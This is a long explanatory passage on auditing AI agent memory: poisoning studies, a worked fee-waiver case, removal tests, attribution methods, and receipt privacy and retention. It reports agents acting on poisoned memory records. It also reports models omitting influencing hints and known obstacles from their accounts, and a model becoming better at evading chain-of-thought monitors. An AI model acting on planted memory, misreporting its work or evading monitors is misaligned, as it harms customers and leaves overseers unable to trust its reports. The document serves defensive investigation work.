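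The search also has to include descendants, the records that the agent wrote after receiving the poisoned one. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed a single malicious text in one early session and followed five memory systems through later ordinary tasks. Among the later sessions in which an agent retrieved malicious content, 18% to 40% involved descendants, depending on the system. In 1% to 8%, the descendants were the only source, so a search for the original records alone would have missed those sessions. With texts refined to suit each system, the share missed rose to as much as 18%.

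Agents often retrieved malicious content without acting on it. In four of the five systems, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in about a quarter of the later sessions that retrieved such content. In the fifth, Mem0, it did so in 14%. The refined texts raised the rate to 64% in one system. A forward search therefore lists the sessions that were exposed, and someone still has to check what the agent did in each one, including payments and messages as well as answers.

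Clean-up can remove too much or too little. When Chen, Xie and colleagues asked the poisoned agents to repair their own memory, without telling them which record was bad, 86.3% of the attempts removed or neutralised the malicious content. Only 56.1% of all attempts did so while keeping every legitimate record they were supposed to keep. With the A-MEM memory system, the success rate ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the agent software and the model, so a good result in one product is weak evidence of how another will perform.

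An operator with receipts and a write log can identify the bad record and its descendants, an advantage those agents lacked. The operator can then remove these records one by one and compare the hashes of all the other records before and after. Restoring the whole store to its state on 29 May would be simpler but would also erase 44 days of legitimate memory.

Sometimes an operator sees the harm but can't tell which of the records on the receipts caused it. Tan and colleagues rank the likely causes by removing each retrieved record in turn, replaying the harmful request, and combining the result with a measure of how badly the record contradicts similar ones. In one of their tests, deleting the records this method identified cut the attack's success rate from 70% to zero, whereas the rate was 74% after deleting the same number of records at random. The method became less reliable when poisoned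 records made up a large share of the store. Tan and colleagues finish analysing every incident before they delete anything, because an early deletion would change what later replays retrieve.

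## Receipts, model explanations and proof of influence

The receipt for 14 October lists m-317 in the model's input, and the answer that C-204 read contains the waiver that m-317 mentions. Most people would conclude that the record caused the answer. They would probably be right, but the receipt doesn't prove it. It is evidence of exposure, which is one of three claims an investigator might make about a record and a response:

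| Claim | Evidence for it | Invented case in which it holds alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Exposure*: the record's text was in the model's input | The receipt | m-291 was in the input, but the agent didn't mention it and would have given the same answer without it |
| *Explanation*: the model reports that it used the record | The model's own text | The agent attributes the waiver to a note on C-204's account. The store holds such a note, but no program read it that morning |
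| *Influence*: the answer would have been different, or less likely, without the record | A comparison of answers with and without the record | m-266 never reached the model, but it took one of the eight places in the search results and kept out a ninth record, which stated the fee |

The scope filter correctly blocked m-266, which belonged to another customer, but only after the search had returned it as one of its eight matches. An investigator who has only a list of injected records can't tell that this happened. A record can also influence an answer through a sub-agent's summary, even if the answer's input never contained the record itself.

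Anyone can ask the agent why it promised a waiver, but its explanation comes from a new model call with its own input. If C-204 asks after an employee has quarantined m-317, the model no longer receives that record and can only guess at a reason from the conversation. The software might also supply m-371, which the memory program made from the mistaken answer, and the agent would then give its own error as the reason.

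Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that such an explanation is of very little use in a dispute, where the first question is who authorised the deal and within what limits. Neely accepts a chat log for an agent that books meetings, but asks for a formal record for one that spends money, commits the business or advises customers, as the internet provider's agent does all day.

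### What models leave out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an early test of such explanations, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

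The design suits this question because the changed answer establishes influence before anyone looks at the explanation. The reasoning texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily complete.

Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. When a hint influenced the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). One kind of hint resembles agent memory because it points the model to an answer it supposedly gave earlier. The reasoning acknowledged this kind least often, at 35.5% across the 12 models.

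The exact percentages call for some caution because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. A multiple-choice exam with a planted hint also differs greatly from a chat about a contract, where a model may have several good reasons for the same answer.

The customer usually sees only the final answer, and this contains much less than the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

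| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An operator who saved only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which came first in the other study, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 92.5% of cases. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, none of 819 answers contained a hint-related word.

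Keyword search is a crude measure. The list includes "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear for other reasons in several thousand tokens of reasoning. The search also misses any acknowledgement that uses different words. The gap between reasoning and answers is probably real, given its size, but the 11.8% could be too high or too low.

A model may also be more likely to leave out information that seems helpful than information that seems harmful. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If this carries over to memory, the model's explanation in the fee case would probably have left out m-317, because "Cancellation fee waived" would have looked helpful.

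Newer models haven't solved the problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. It found that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

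These results concern reports on finished work, but an operator could see the same fault when an agent uses memory. An agent whose memory search timed out might answer C-204 without mentioning that it had seen none of her records. A receipt would show the failed search, whatever the agent wrote.

Operators who can get the reasoning text should save it, but they shouldn't count on it staying as informative as it was in Young's tests. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's finding that, in at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

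### Citations

Some systems have the model cite the documents it answers from, and an operator could do the same with memory records. The agent would then add "[m-317]" after the sentence about the fee. Because the model generates this label itself, the label is a kind of explanation, even though it looks like a receipt.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the model used that document to produce the statement. A model that already knows the answer can instead *post-rationalise* by finding a document that agrees with it. It may even cite a document that contains the right word but doesn't support the statement.

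Most evaluations score only correctness, according to *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). It names three research systems, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that train models to search while they reason. The papers introducing them report answer quality, but none reports how many of the citations are faithful.

A correct citation is enough for a customer who wants to check a statement, but an investigator needs a faithful one, which points to a record the model actually used. Suppose the agent gives a notice period of 30 days and cites a memory record with the same figure, but the model knew the figure from its training. If the company changes the period to 60 days and updates the record, the agent may keep telling customers 30. An operator who relied on the citation would have expected the update to change the answer.

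van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to find out how it decides whether to attach a citation. They used activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and watch whether the output changes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they traced the decision to a particular group of components, which seemed to rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the document refer to the same person or thing.

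By that rule, any answer about C-204 would tend to cite records that mention C-204. The model is small and dates from 2024, so larger ones may cite more accurately. But the study gives a reason why a plausible citation can point to the wrong record, and an operator can't rule this out by reading citations.

### ChatGPT's Sources panel

OpenAI introduced memory sources in ChatGPT in May 2026. They may appear in a Sources panel below an answer that uses personal context. According to OpenAI's help page, the panel can list past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (a user's standing directions to ChatGPT), files and emails from a connected account. OpenAI warns there that the list may be incomplete.

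This list is a partial receipt if software lists what it supplied to the model, but an explanation, with the weaknesses described above, if the model names what it used. VentureBeat calls it "model-reported context", but OpenAI's help page and announcement don't specify what compiles the list. The help page describes the sources as information that "contributed to personalization", which is a claim about influence, but doesn't explain how OpenAI establishes that influence.

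A company whose employees use ChatGPT may have its own log of the documents its systems supplied. VentureBeat warns that the panel then becomes a "competing context log". For example, an employee might send in a screenshot of the panel showing two past chats, while the company's log shows a policy file and no chats. The article advises companies to decide beforehand which record to trust when the two disagree.

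For files that the company's own software supplied, an investigator should rely on the log. But the two records in this example can disagree without either being wrong, because the panel can leave out a file and the company's log doesn't cover the memory that ChatGPT keeps for itself. The two chats listed in the panel may be the only sign that an old conversation affected the answer, so an investigator who dismissed the panel would lose a lead.

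The panel is still useful to a user who wants to fix an outdated memory or mark a source as not relevant. But people are better at spotting mistakes about themselves than mistakes about a company's rules, and a panel that showed C-204 the words "Cancellation fee waived" would only have reassured her. VentureBeat quotes Malcolm Harkins, HiddenLayer's chief trust and security officer, who considers memory sources "directionally useful but insufficient on its own" for businesses.

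### Removal tests

Even a complete receipt doesn't show which injected records affected the response. The investigator needs an experiment to find out whether m-317 did. In a *removal test*, they run the model on the rebuilt input many times with the record and many times without it, then compare the answers.

For C-204's response, the investigator runs each version 20 times. With m-317 in the input, 18 of the 20 answers promise a waiver. Without it, one does. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates:

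18/20 − 1/20 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

With only 20 runs a side, this figure is too rough to quote to two decimal places. Newcombe's 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.58 to 0.93, so the effect is certainly large. If the counts had been 12 and 9, the difference of 0.15 could easily have been chance, and the investigator would have needed hundreds of runs to find out whether the effect was real.

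Running each version once would be a poor test even here. If the true rates are 90% and 5%, the chance of getting a waiver promise with m-317 and none without it is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. About one investigator in seven would get some other result and might conclude that m-317 had no influence.

The provider may also want to know whether C-204 would have received the promise without m-317. The agent promises a waiver in about 90 of 100 runs with the record and about five of 100 without it. So at most five of the 90 promises would have happened anyway, and at least 85 of the 90, or 94%, depended on the record, which is as close as a removal test can get to proving influence on one past answer.

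The model also promised a waiver once without m-317. This means that it sometimes makes that promise with no such record in its input, so correcting the memory store will not prevent every false promise.

The comparison is fair only if m-317 is the only thing that changes. The software must not search again or fill the freed space, because that might bring in m-083. *MeClear* (2026), a method for removing harmful memories from an agent's input, fixes the set of retrieved records before the first test and then uses only subsets of it. *MemCredit* (2026), a method for agents that carry out long tasks on websites, also keeps the remaining records in their original order.

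Removing a record still makes the input shorter and moves later records up. An investigator can add a third version that replaces m-317 with an irrelevant record of the same length. If that version also produces about one promise in 20, the change in length didn't cause the difference.

The record's content may also survive elsewhere in the input. If the agent had already mentioned the waiver earlier in the chat, deleting m-317 would leave that mention in place, and the agent would probably still make the promise. The test would then show no effect, even though the promise originally came from the record. The investigator has to remove every passage that came from the record, or test the first response that used it.

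When an agent makes several model calls, the investigator must also choose how far to follow each run. *MemCredit* includes this horizon in its definition of a memory's effect. Removing a record might not change the next call but might greatly change the final answer, perhaps because the agent looks up a different document two steps later.

Someone has to decide which answers contain a promise, ideally without knowing which version of the input produced each one. It also helps to judge separately whether a record changed an answer and whether it improved it. *ConMem* (2026) generates one response with a memory and one without it. One AI judge compares their quality without being told which is which, and another assesses whether the memory was used and made a material difference. If the memory wasn't used or made no material difference, the effect counts as neutral, even if the first judge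 preferred one response. Without this rule, chance variation between the two responses could be mistaken for an effect of memory.

Removing m-317 shows that it mattered, but not what was wrong with it. To find out, the investigator can replace version 2 with the text of version 1, "Cancellation fee waived if customer stays until March", and run the test again. If the unconditional promises almost disappear, the missing condition caused them. If the agent now offers C-204 a waiver on condition that she stays until March, the record's scope was also wrong, because that offer was only for C-118. The provider needs both results because restoring the condition and restricting the scope are separate repairs.

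### When records overlap or interact

Removing one record at a time works well if only one record could have caused the answer. Suppose instead that m-198, another of the six injected records, had also mentioned a waived fee. The investigator tests all four combinations:

| Records in the input | Answers that promise a waiver |
|---|---|
| m-317 and m-198 | 18 of 20 |
| m-317 without m-198 | 18 of 20 |
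| m-198 without m-317 | 17 of 20 |
| Neither | 1 of 20 |

Removing m-317 alone lowers the rate from 0.90 to 0.85, and removing m-198 alone doesn't lower it. Removing both almost ends the promises, so someone who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that neither record mattered. *MemCredit* describes the same problem for two memories that contain the same necessary fact, and *MeClear* describes it for several harmful memories. This may be the normal case in an attack, since an attacker can plant the same instruction more than once.

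*MemCredit* therefore defines a record's effect relative to a particular set of other records. If V(S) is the average outcome with the set S in the input, then the effect of record *m* is

Δ(S) = V(S with *m*) − V(S).

The effect of m-317 is 0.05 when m-198 is also present and 0.85 when it isn't. Both figures are correct because the effect depends on which other records are present, so a report that gives a figure should state which ones were.

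An investigator can get a single figure for each record by using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages a record's effect over every order in which the records could enter the input. If m-317 enters first, it adds 0.85, and if it enters second, it adds 0.05, so its share is the average, 0.45. By the same calculation, m-198 gets the average of 0.80 and 0, or 0.40. The two shares add up to the full 0.85.

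Some records affect a response only in combination. One might state that the company waives cancellation fees for loyal customers, and another that C-204 has been a customer for 12 years. If the promise requires both, removing either one prevents it, so each single-removal test shows an effect of 0.85. Adding these gives 1.70, twice the records' total effect. The Shapley value would give each record half of 0.85, or about 0.43, but that doesn't show that correcting either record would be enough to prevent the promise, so the table of combinations is more useful here than the scores.

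### Testing many records at once

The number of combinations doubles with each added record. The six records on C-204's receipt have 64 combinations, which take 1,280 model calls at 20 runs each. Thirty records have more than a billion combinations. Removing one record at a time from C-204's input takes only seven versions and 140 calls, but it can go wrong in the ways just described.

*Context attribution* is a compromise. These methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output from a limited number of trials. A well-known example is *ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which works in four steps:

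1. Take the answer that the model originally gave.
2. Make a few dozen versions of the input, leaving out a random selection of the sources each time.
3. For each version, calculate how likely the model would be to produce the original answer.
4. Find the weights that best predict these likelihoods from which sources were present.

With six memory records, the fitted formula is

score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₆*v*₆,

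where *v* is 1 if a record is in the input and 0 if it isn't. The score is the likelihood of the answer on a logarithmic scale, and *b* is the score with no records at all. A large positive weight means that the record made the answer more likely. The fitting procedure prefers solutions in which most weights are zero, since most sources usually contribute little.

Because each version leaves out several records, some versions will lack both m-317 and m-198, so the method can detect duplicates that single removals miss. But a simple sum can't represent records that work only in combination. If fitted to the four promise rates above, it would give m-317 and m-198 weights of 0.45 and 0.40, the same as their Shapley values, and those weights wouldn't show that either record was sufficient. Once the method has narrowed six records down to two, those two are worth testing in all four combinations.

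*ContextCite* also needs the probability that the model assigns to a given text, which many hosted models don't provide. An operator who can't get it can count promises instead, though this takes more runs. Counting also has an advantage over using the likelihood of the original answer, which depends on exact wording and so could give a high weight to a record that only made the agent more formal.

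Several 2026 projects apply these ideas to agent memory. *MeClear* quickly screens records by removing each in turn, then estimates Shapley values. It leaves harmful records out of the input for the current request but doesn't change the store, so a mistaken exclusion isn't permanent. *MemCredit* learns to predict how much a memory will help in a given context by comparing results with and without it.

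Random variation is a problem for all of these methods. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) lists as a limitation that its method assumes the model always gives identical results for identical inputs. In practice, the results can differ because of the same rounding and batching effects that affected the provider's reruns. An operator who uses such a method should repeat each trial, or at least run the whole analysis twice and check whether the same records rank highest.

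*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that when a system always retrieves the same number of memories, the logged outcomes can't determine how much any of them contributed. For such a system, looking for patterns in existing receipts takes less work than running experiments, but it can't establish how much m-317 influenced the responses, even if those with m-317 promise waivers far more often than those without it.

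Suppose, for example, that every response receives exactly five records, and each record adds its own fixed amount to a starting value. If every record's amount rises by 0.1 and the starting value falls by 0.5, the total for every response stays the same. The log therefore fits both sets of amounts equally well, even though a record that helps in one set may do harm in the other. A program that learns these amounts from the log will still produce numbers, but its own assumptions determine which set it produces.

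The internet provider partly avoids this problem, because its scope filter and length limit vary the number of records. But the search returns m-317 mainly when customers ask about cancelling, and waivers come up in those conversations anyway, so comparing logged responses would tend to exaggerate the record's influence. The provider could leave out records at random in a small share of live responses, but some customers would then get worse answers, which rerunning saved inputs avoids.

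A result from one input doesn't necessarily apply to others. Of the 14 responses that received version 2 of m-317, only three promised a waiver. The effect of 0.85 applies to C-204's question, with her records and that model build. For a customer who asked about notice periods, the effect could be close to zero.

### What an explanation adds

Removal tests can only check records that someone thinks to test, and a receipt that lists six records doesn't show how the model interpreted them. The model's own account is useful here because it provides a hypothesis about reasons, which the investigator can test like any other.

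Suppose the provider saved the reasoning text for C-204's response, and it contains the sentence "The note has no customer name, so this must be company policy." If this explanation is right, adding a name should change the answer. The investigator changes the record to "Cancellation fee waived for customer C-118" and runs the model another 20 times. If the promises fall to about one in 20, the result supports the explanation. The provider also learns that personal offers in memory should name the customer in the text, as a second defence in case the scope is wrong again. The removal test would not have suggested this.

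The agent may also explain its answer by citing something outside memory. For example, it might say it promised the waiver because C-204 had mentioned being a customer for 12 years. The receipt has no row for that remark because it is part of the conversation. The investigator can delete the remark from the rebuilt input, leave m-317 where it was, run the model 20 times, and count again how many answers promise a waiver. If 18 of the 20 still do, the remark made little or no difference.

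## Who may read receipts and how long to keep them

The provider's investigator had to open 14 receipts belonging to 11 customers to explain one false promise, and most of those customers had not complained. At a million responses a day, the provider's audit log grows by 365 million receipts a year, each linking a customer number to something that customer asked about. Anyone who can search the log can learn a great deal about customers unrelated to an inquiry.

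### What a receipt reveals without any record text

The receipt for 14 October contains no text from memory, but its search text, "cost of ending contract early", shows that C-204 was thinking of leaving. A sales team with access could phone her with an offer that afternoon. In a clinic, the same field might contain "stopping lithium before pregnancy", which reveals a probable diagnosis of bipolar disorder and a plan to become pregnant that she may not have mentioned to her family.

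A receipt can still reveal private information after the search text is removed. If the store is named "psychiatry", a reader can guess the kind of illness. The provider's retention team numbers its sessions separately, so a record made from session s-88 must concern a customer who talked about cancelling. The two filtered-out records disclose that C-118 and C-377 are customers. That hardly matters for an internet provider, but similar entries would matter for a debt adviser or an addiction clinic.

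The times on receipts can also reveal personal information. NIST warns of this in its discussion of AU-3, the control on the content of audit records, which STIGViewer reproduces. It says an audit trail may disclose personal information through the inputs it contains or through patterns and times of use. For example, a month of receipts from 3 a.m. can suggest that a customer isn't sleeping, whatever the questions were about.

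Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants show how much such details can disclose. According to Microsoft, a record lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, with their names, addresses and sensitivity labels. *Copilot interaction events overview*, an older Microsoft page, marks resource identifiers, site addresses, file names and even message identifiers as personal information. One of its sample records, for a chat in Word, contains neither the prompt nor the answer, but the address of the open document includes the user's account name and the file name "AboutElephants.docx". A file name such as "Redundancies-March.docx" would have disclosed the redundancies to anyone reading the record.

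Saving the embedding of a search instead of its text is not safe. Neo4j cautions that embeddings, metadata and logs may expose information even when the message is encrypted.

A receipt has to include some revealing information to be useful. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists what NIST expects an audit record to establish: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people and things involved. An additional control, myctrl.tools' *AU-3(3) Limit Personally Identifiable Information Elements*, restricts the personal information in audit records to elements identified in a privacy risk assessment. C-204's customer number is enough to identify her, so the receipt doesn't need her name or address. The search text is harder to justify as a permanent field, because an investigator needs it only for some faults. It makes sense to store it separately,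 with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date.

Microsoft similarly stores the chat text of agents built with Copilot Studio apart from the audit event, which contains only an identifier for the transcript. An employee who can see only the audit log learns that a conversation took place, but needs a second product to read it. An administrator can also set the retention period for the text to zero days. In the fee case, that setting would have protected C-204's words, but the provider could not have established what the agent promised her.

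### Guessing a hashed record

In the partial reconstruction, the investigator recovered "Cancellation fee waived" by guessing short sentences until a hash matched. An employee could misuse the same method to find a patient's diagnosis. Suppose the clinic's receipts include a hash of the record "Patient has type 2 diabetes". A curious employee can put each of 70,000 diagnoses into 1,000 likely sentences, hash all 70 million results, and look for a match. An ordinary graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second with a standard method such as SHA-256, so the hashing takes less than a tenth of a second.

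Adding a random value, called a *salt*, to the text before hashing it wouldn't help much. The receipt must include the salt so that an investigator can check the hash later, and the employee can read it there.

A *keyed hash* combines the text with a secret key. With HMAC, the usual method, the software would compute

fingerprint = HMAC(key; record identifier, version, text).

Without the key, the employee can't calculate the fingerprint of any guess. A random 32-byte key has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible values, far too many to try. The formula includes the identifier and version so that two records with the same text have different fingerprints. Otherwise, an employee who knew one patient's diagnosis could find every other patient with an identical record.

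Anyone who can use the key can still test guesses. The key should therefore stay inside a separate service that calculates fingerprints on request, logs each request and limits how many a person can make. With a limit of ten requests a second, testing 70 million guesses would take 81 days. An investigator can still use the service to check a suspected text.

The provider must also avoid losing the key, because every fingerprint would be useless without it. Each receipt should include the number of the key that the software used, and the provider must keep old keys as long as it wants to check old receipts. The hash of the whole input also needs a key. Without one, someone who could reconstruct everything in an input except one short record could use the hash to guess that record.

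### Which fields each reader sees

A receipt should be at least as restricted as the most restricted record it names. Otherwise, an employee who isn't allowed to open a record could learn from the receipt that it exists, where it came from and whom it concerns. If R(*m*) is the set of people who may read record *m*, the people who may read a complete receipt are

R(*m*₁) ∩ R(*m*₂) ∩ … ∩ R(*m*ₙ),

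which means those who may read every record on it. C-204's receipt names nine records, including one about C-118 and one about C-377. She may read neither, so under this rule she can't see her own receipt in full, and nor can an employee who handles only her account.

Most readers should therefore get a view that the software prepares for their role:

| Reader | Fields in the view | Fields left out |
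|---|---|---|
| C-204 | Response, time, her own search text, the records about her with their text, and a short description of each general record | Anything about other customers, employees' names, ranks, hashes |
| Support staff | Response, time, model, the caller's records and general records, whether each one was injected, clipped or quarantined | Search text, other customers' records and sessions, hashes |
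| Investigator | Every field of the receipts that belong to the inquiry | Receipts outside the inquiry |
| Security administrator | Receipt format, time of arrival, size, failed deliveries, and the log of who read what | Customers, search text, records, sessions |
| Outside auditor | All fields of a sample, with codes in place of customer and employee identifiers and with search text removed | Real identities, and text unless a finding depends on it |
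| The agent | None | All |

C-204's view should omit the search ranks as well as the rows for m-266 and m-275. Otherwise she would see ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 and could tell that the records at 4 and 7 were missing. The line "8 retrieved, less 2 for scope" would confirm this, so her view should count only the records it shows, which are six in the input and one, m-083, that didn't fit. The description of m-317 must omit its source session, which was C-118's.

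Support staff need to see enough of a receipt to answer a call and open an inquiry. They don't need to know that C-204 had asked about leaving before she phoned, so the search text is withheld from them in the table. Their access should also end when they close the case.

The investigator has to search all receipts for version 2 of m-317, but doesn't need permission to read them all. The search can return a list of response identifiers, and the software can then open only the 14 matching receipts and record the inquiry's number against each one. This would prevent an investigator from looking up a neighbour out of curiosity.

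The security administrator keeps the log running but does not need to read its contents. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* gives a reason to divide such privileges further: people with privileged access who are themselves subject to an audit could interfere with the logging or change the records. At the provider, nobody on the team that runs the consolidation job should administer the receipts that show what the job did.

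In a sample for an outside auditor, each ID must have the same code throughout. If C-204 is always P1 and C-118 is always P2, the auditor can still check that the scope filter kept P2's record out of P1's response. The auditor can't check keyed hashes without help, but can pick some records and watch the hashing service recompute their fingerprints.

When someone asks to read a record through a receipt, the software should check both the record's current restrictions and those on the receipt, and apply whichever are stricter. The receipt for 14 October gives the scope of m-317 as "all customers", which was true at the time. Since the repair, the record has belonged only to C-118's sessions, so an employee who looks up the receipt in December shouldn't be able to read the record's text under the old scope.

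When a user shares a conversation, its receipt should stay private. OpenAI leaves Memory Sources out when a ChatGPT user shares a conversation through a link. Someone who sends a friend a restaurant recommendation may not want to include the past chat about a stomach illness that led to it. The shared copy can safely include the reference number shown beside an answer, provided that the software checks the reader's permission every time someone tries to open the receipt. Random reference numbers are better than consecutive ones, because anyone who sees resp-5518 can guess that resp-5519 exists.

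**The agent gets no access to receipts.** If it could read them, a customer's question or a malicious document could lead it to reveal which other customers had received m-317. Its explanations would also no longer be separate evidence, since it could repeat what the receipt listed. If it could change receipts, a bug or an attacker's instructions could cause it to remove evidence of its own mistakes.

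The program that writes receipts should run under its own account, in a directory that the agent's tools can't open. That account should have permission only to add entries. Withholding a "read receipts" tool from the agent is not enough, because many agents can open files and run commands, and the local queue that holds receipts during an outage is a file on the same machine. NIST lists append, along with read, write, execute and delete, as an action that an organisation can permit separately for each process, role or user.

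If C-204 asks the agent what it remembers about her, the agent can direct her to the page with her own view. The page works even if the agent misunderstands the question.

### Logging who reads the log

The software should log every attempt to open or search receipts, including failed ones. Each entry should record who made the attempt, when, which receipts they saw, in which view, and for which inquiry or customer case. Reading this access log adds one entry to it, but writing that entry involves no further reading, so the logging doesn't continue endlessly.

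The entries are useful only if someone examines them. NIST requires organisations that adopt its controls to review audit records at intervals they choose, and to alert designated staff when they detect unauthorised access to audit information. A program at the provider can do the first check by listing employees who opened a customer's receipts without an open case for that customer. A person should review the remaining entries for patterns such as an employee opening the same customer's receipts every week under different case numbers.

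NIST also lists stronger, optional restrictions. One gives selected privileged users read-only access, so that they can't delete records to hide what they did. Another requires two authorised people to approve the movement or deletion of audit information, and NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion less likely. For receipts, two approvals are worthwhile before any deletion outside the normal schedule. Requiring two approvals for every read would slow the handling of ordinary complaints, and staff would soon approve each other's requests without looking.

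Customers may have a right to some of the access log. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why the bank had consulted their data. The customer generally had no right to the names of employees who consulted it on the bank's instructions, unless those names were essential for exercising the customer's rights. If an access log doesn't record the reason for each read, it would be hard to tell a customer why their data was consulted.

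**Emergency access.** The engineer on duty may need to read receipts when the person who normally approves access is unavailable, for example to find out why the agent started quoting one customer's records to another late on a Sunday. Once the engineer enters a reason, the software can give access to the past few hours of receipts for, say, four hours, and it should alert the head of security immediately. The next working day, somebody other than the engineer checks the access log against that reason.

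The time limit matters because temporary permissions are easy to forget and can outlast the emergency. The review discourages people from using the emergency route just because it is quicker. The security rule of HIPAA, the US law on health information, requires a similar procedure for the health data itself. As reproduced by FindLaw, the rule calls for a way to obtain necessary electronic health information during an emergency. NIST drops two-person approval only when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response, so an urgent billing complaint would not qualify.

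### When a memory is deleted but its receipt remains

On 1 December, after the inquiry has closed, C-118 asks the provider to delete everything its agent remembers about the fee offer. An employee deletes m-317 from the memory store, but the text of all its versions remains in the protected version history. The record's number, source and hash remain on 14 receipts for 11 customers and on the receipts for C-118's own conversations. More copies are in the backups and the inquiry's files. If the provider saves full inputs, those that included m-317 also contain its text.

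Neo4j's library can mark conversations older than a chosen age as archived, but this doesn't delete their messages or automatically exclude them from searches. Setting the age also doesn't start the archiving job.

OpenAI discloses a similar delay in ChatGPT, where it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. A fixed limit is a fair compromise because it leaves some time to investigate a fault and gives the user a date by which the log should be gone, but the time may be too short. If the provider had deleted m-317 on 14 October under a 30-day limit, the log would have expired on 13 November, a week before the late complaint in the partial reconstruction.

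The provider has three ways to remove C-118's information from receipts, each of which leaves it able to prove different things:

| Method | What the provider can still prove about C-204's response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the fields about C-118 | A record went into the input in third place, and someone later removed its details | An append-only log doesn't permit edits, and older backups keep the original |
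| Destroy the key that encrypts those fields | The same, and the stored receipt itself has not changed | Information under the wrong key stays readable, and nobody can undo a mistake |
| Delete the whole receipt after a short period | Nothing, unless an inquiry has already copied the receipt | A customer may complain after the deadline |

**Redaction** is simple to explain to a customer and works well for copies that leave the company, such as C-204's view. It works poorly for the stored receipt, because whoever can remove C-118's details can also remove evidence, and a check for altered receipts would flag the change. The provider can reduce this problem by keeping personal details in a separate table, putting only a random reference on the receipt, and deleting the table row instead of editing the receipt.

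**Destroying a key** erases data without editing the log. The software encrypts each customer's revealing fields with a key that belongs only to that customer. When the provider destroys every copy of the key, all encrypted copies of those fields, including those in backups, become unreadable at once. The encrypted fields should include the record's fingerprint, because otherwise someone with access to the hashing service could still confirm a guess about the record's text. The record's number and version can stay readable because they mean little to a stranger once the text is gone, and the provider can still use them to show that the same record reached 14 responses.

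Deciding whose key to use is the hard part. Version 2 of m-317 had the scope "all customers", so software that chose by scope would have encrypted its details with a general key, and destroying C-118's key would not have made them unreadable. Choosing by source session gives the right key, but only if the write log lists every source. When a record draws on two customers' sessions, the software can encrypt its details with one customer's key and then encrypt the result with the other's, so that destroying either key makes the details unreadable.

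**Short retention** needs no special keys and no decisions about individual fields. It also limits how much a thief or a dishonest employee can take about any customer, while the other two methods do this only for customers who make a request. The drawback is that receipts may be gone by the time a customer complains or someone investigates an attack that took weeks to appear. For example, the poisoned payment instruction described earlier went unused for 44 days.

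Combining the last two methods seems best, with different periods for different parts. For the internet provider, a reasonable starting point might be:

| Part | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full inputs, if saved | 30 days | They contain whole conversations |
| Search text | 90 days | Staff use it mainly to find faults in the search, usually soon after they occur |
| The rest of the receipt, with the record versions it refers to | 13 months | A customer on a yearly contract may notice a wrong promise only on the final bill |
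| Log of who read receipts | 25 months | Misuse may come to light after the receipt has gone |

If someone deletes a memory, the details that identify its subject should disappear earlier. The software can calculate their expiry date as

the earlier of: response date + 13 months, or deletion date + 30 days.

For C-118, who asked on 1 December, this gives a date of 31 December. An open inquiry suspends both limits, but only for the receipts it needs. If C-118 had asked on 20 October, while the provider was still investigating, the right course would have been to take m-317 out of use, let only the investigator read its receipts, explain the delay to C-118 and destroy the key once the case closed.

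### What the law requires

No law discussed here specifically requires a memory receipt. HIPAA and the EU's AI Act impose general duties to log activity, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs any personal data in an operator's logs. A receipt can help an operator meet these duties, but none of the provisions mentions memory records, their versions or their place in a model's input.

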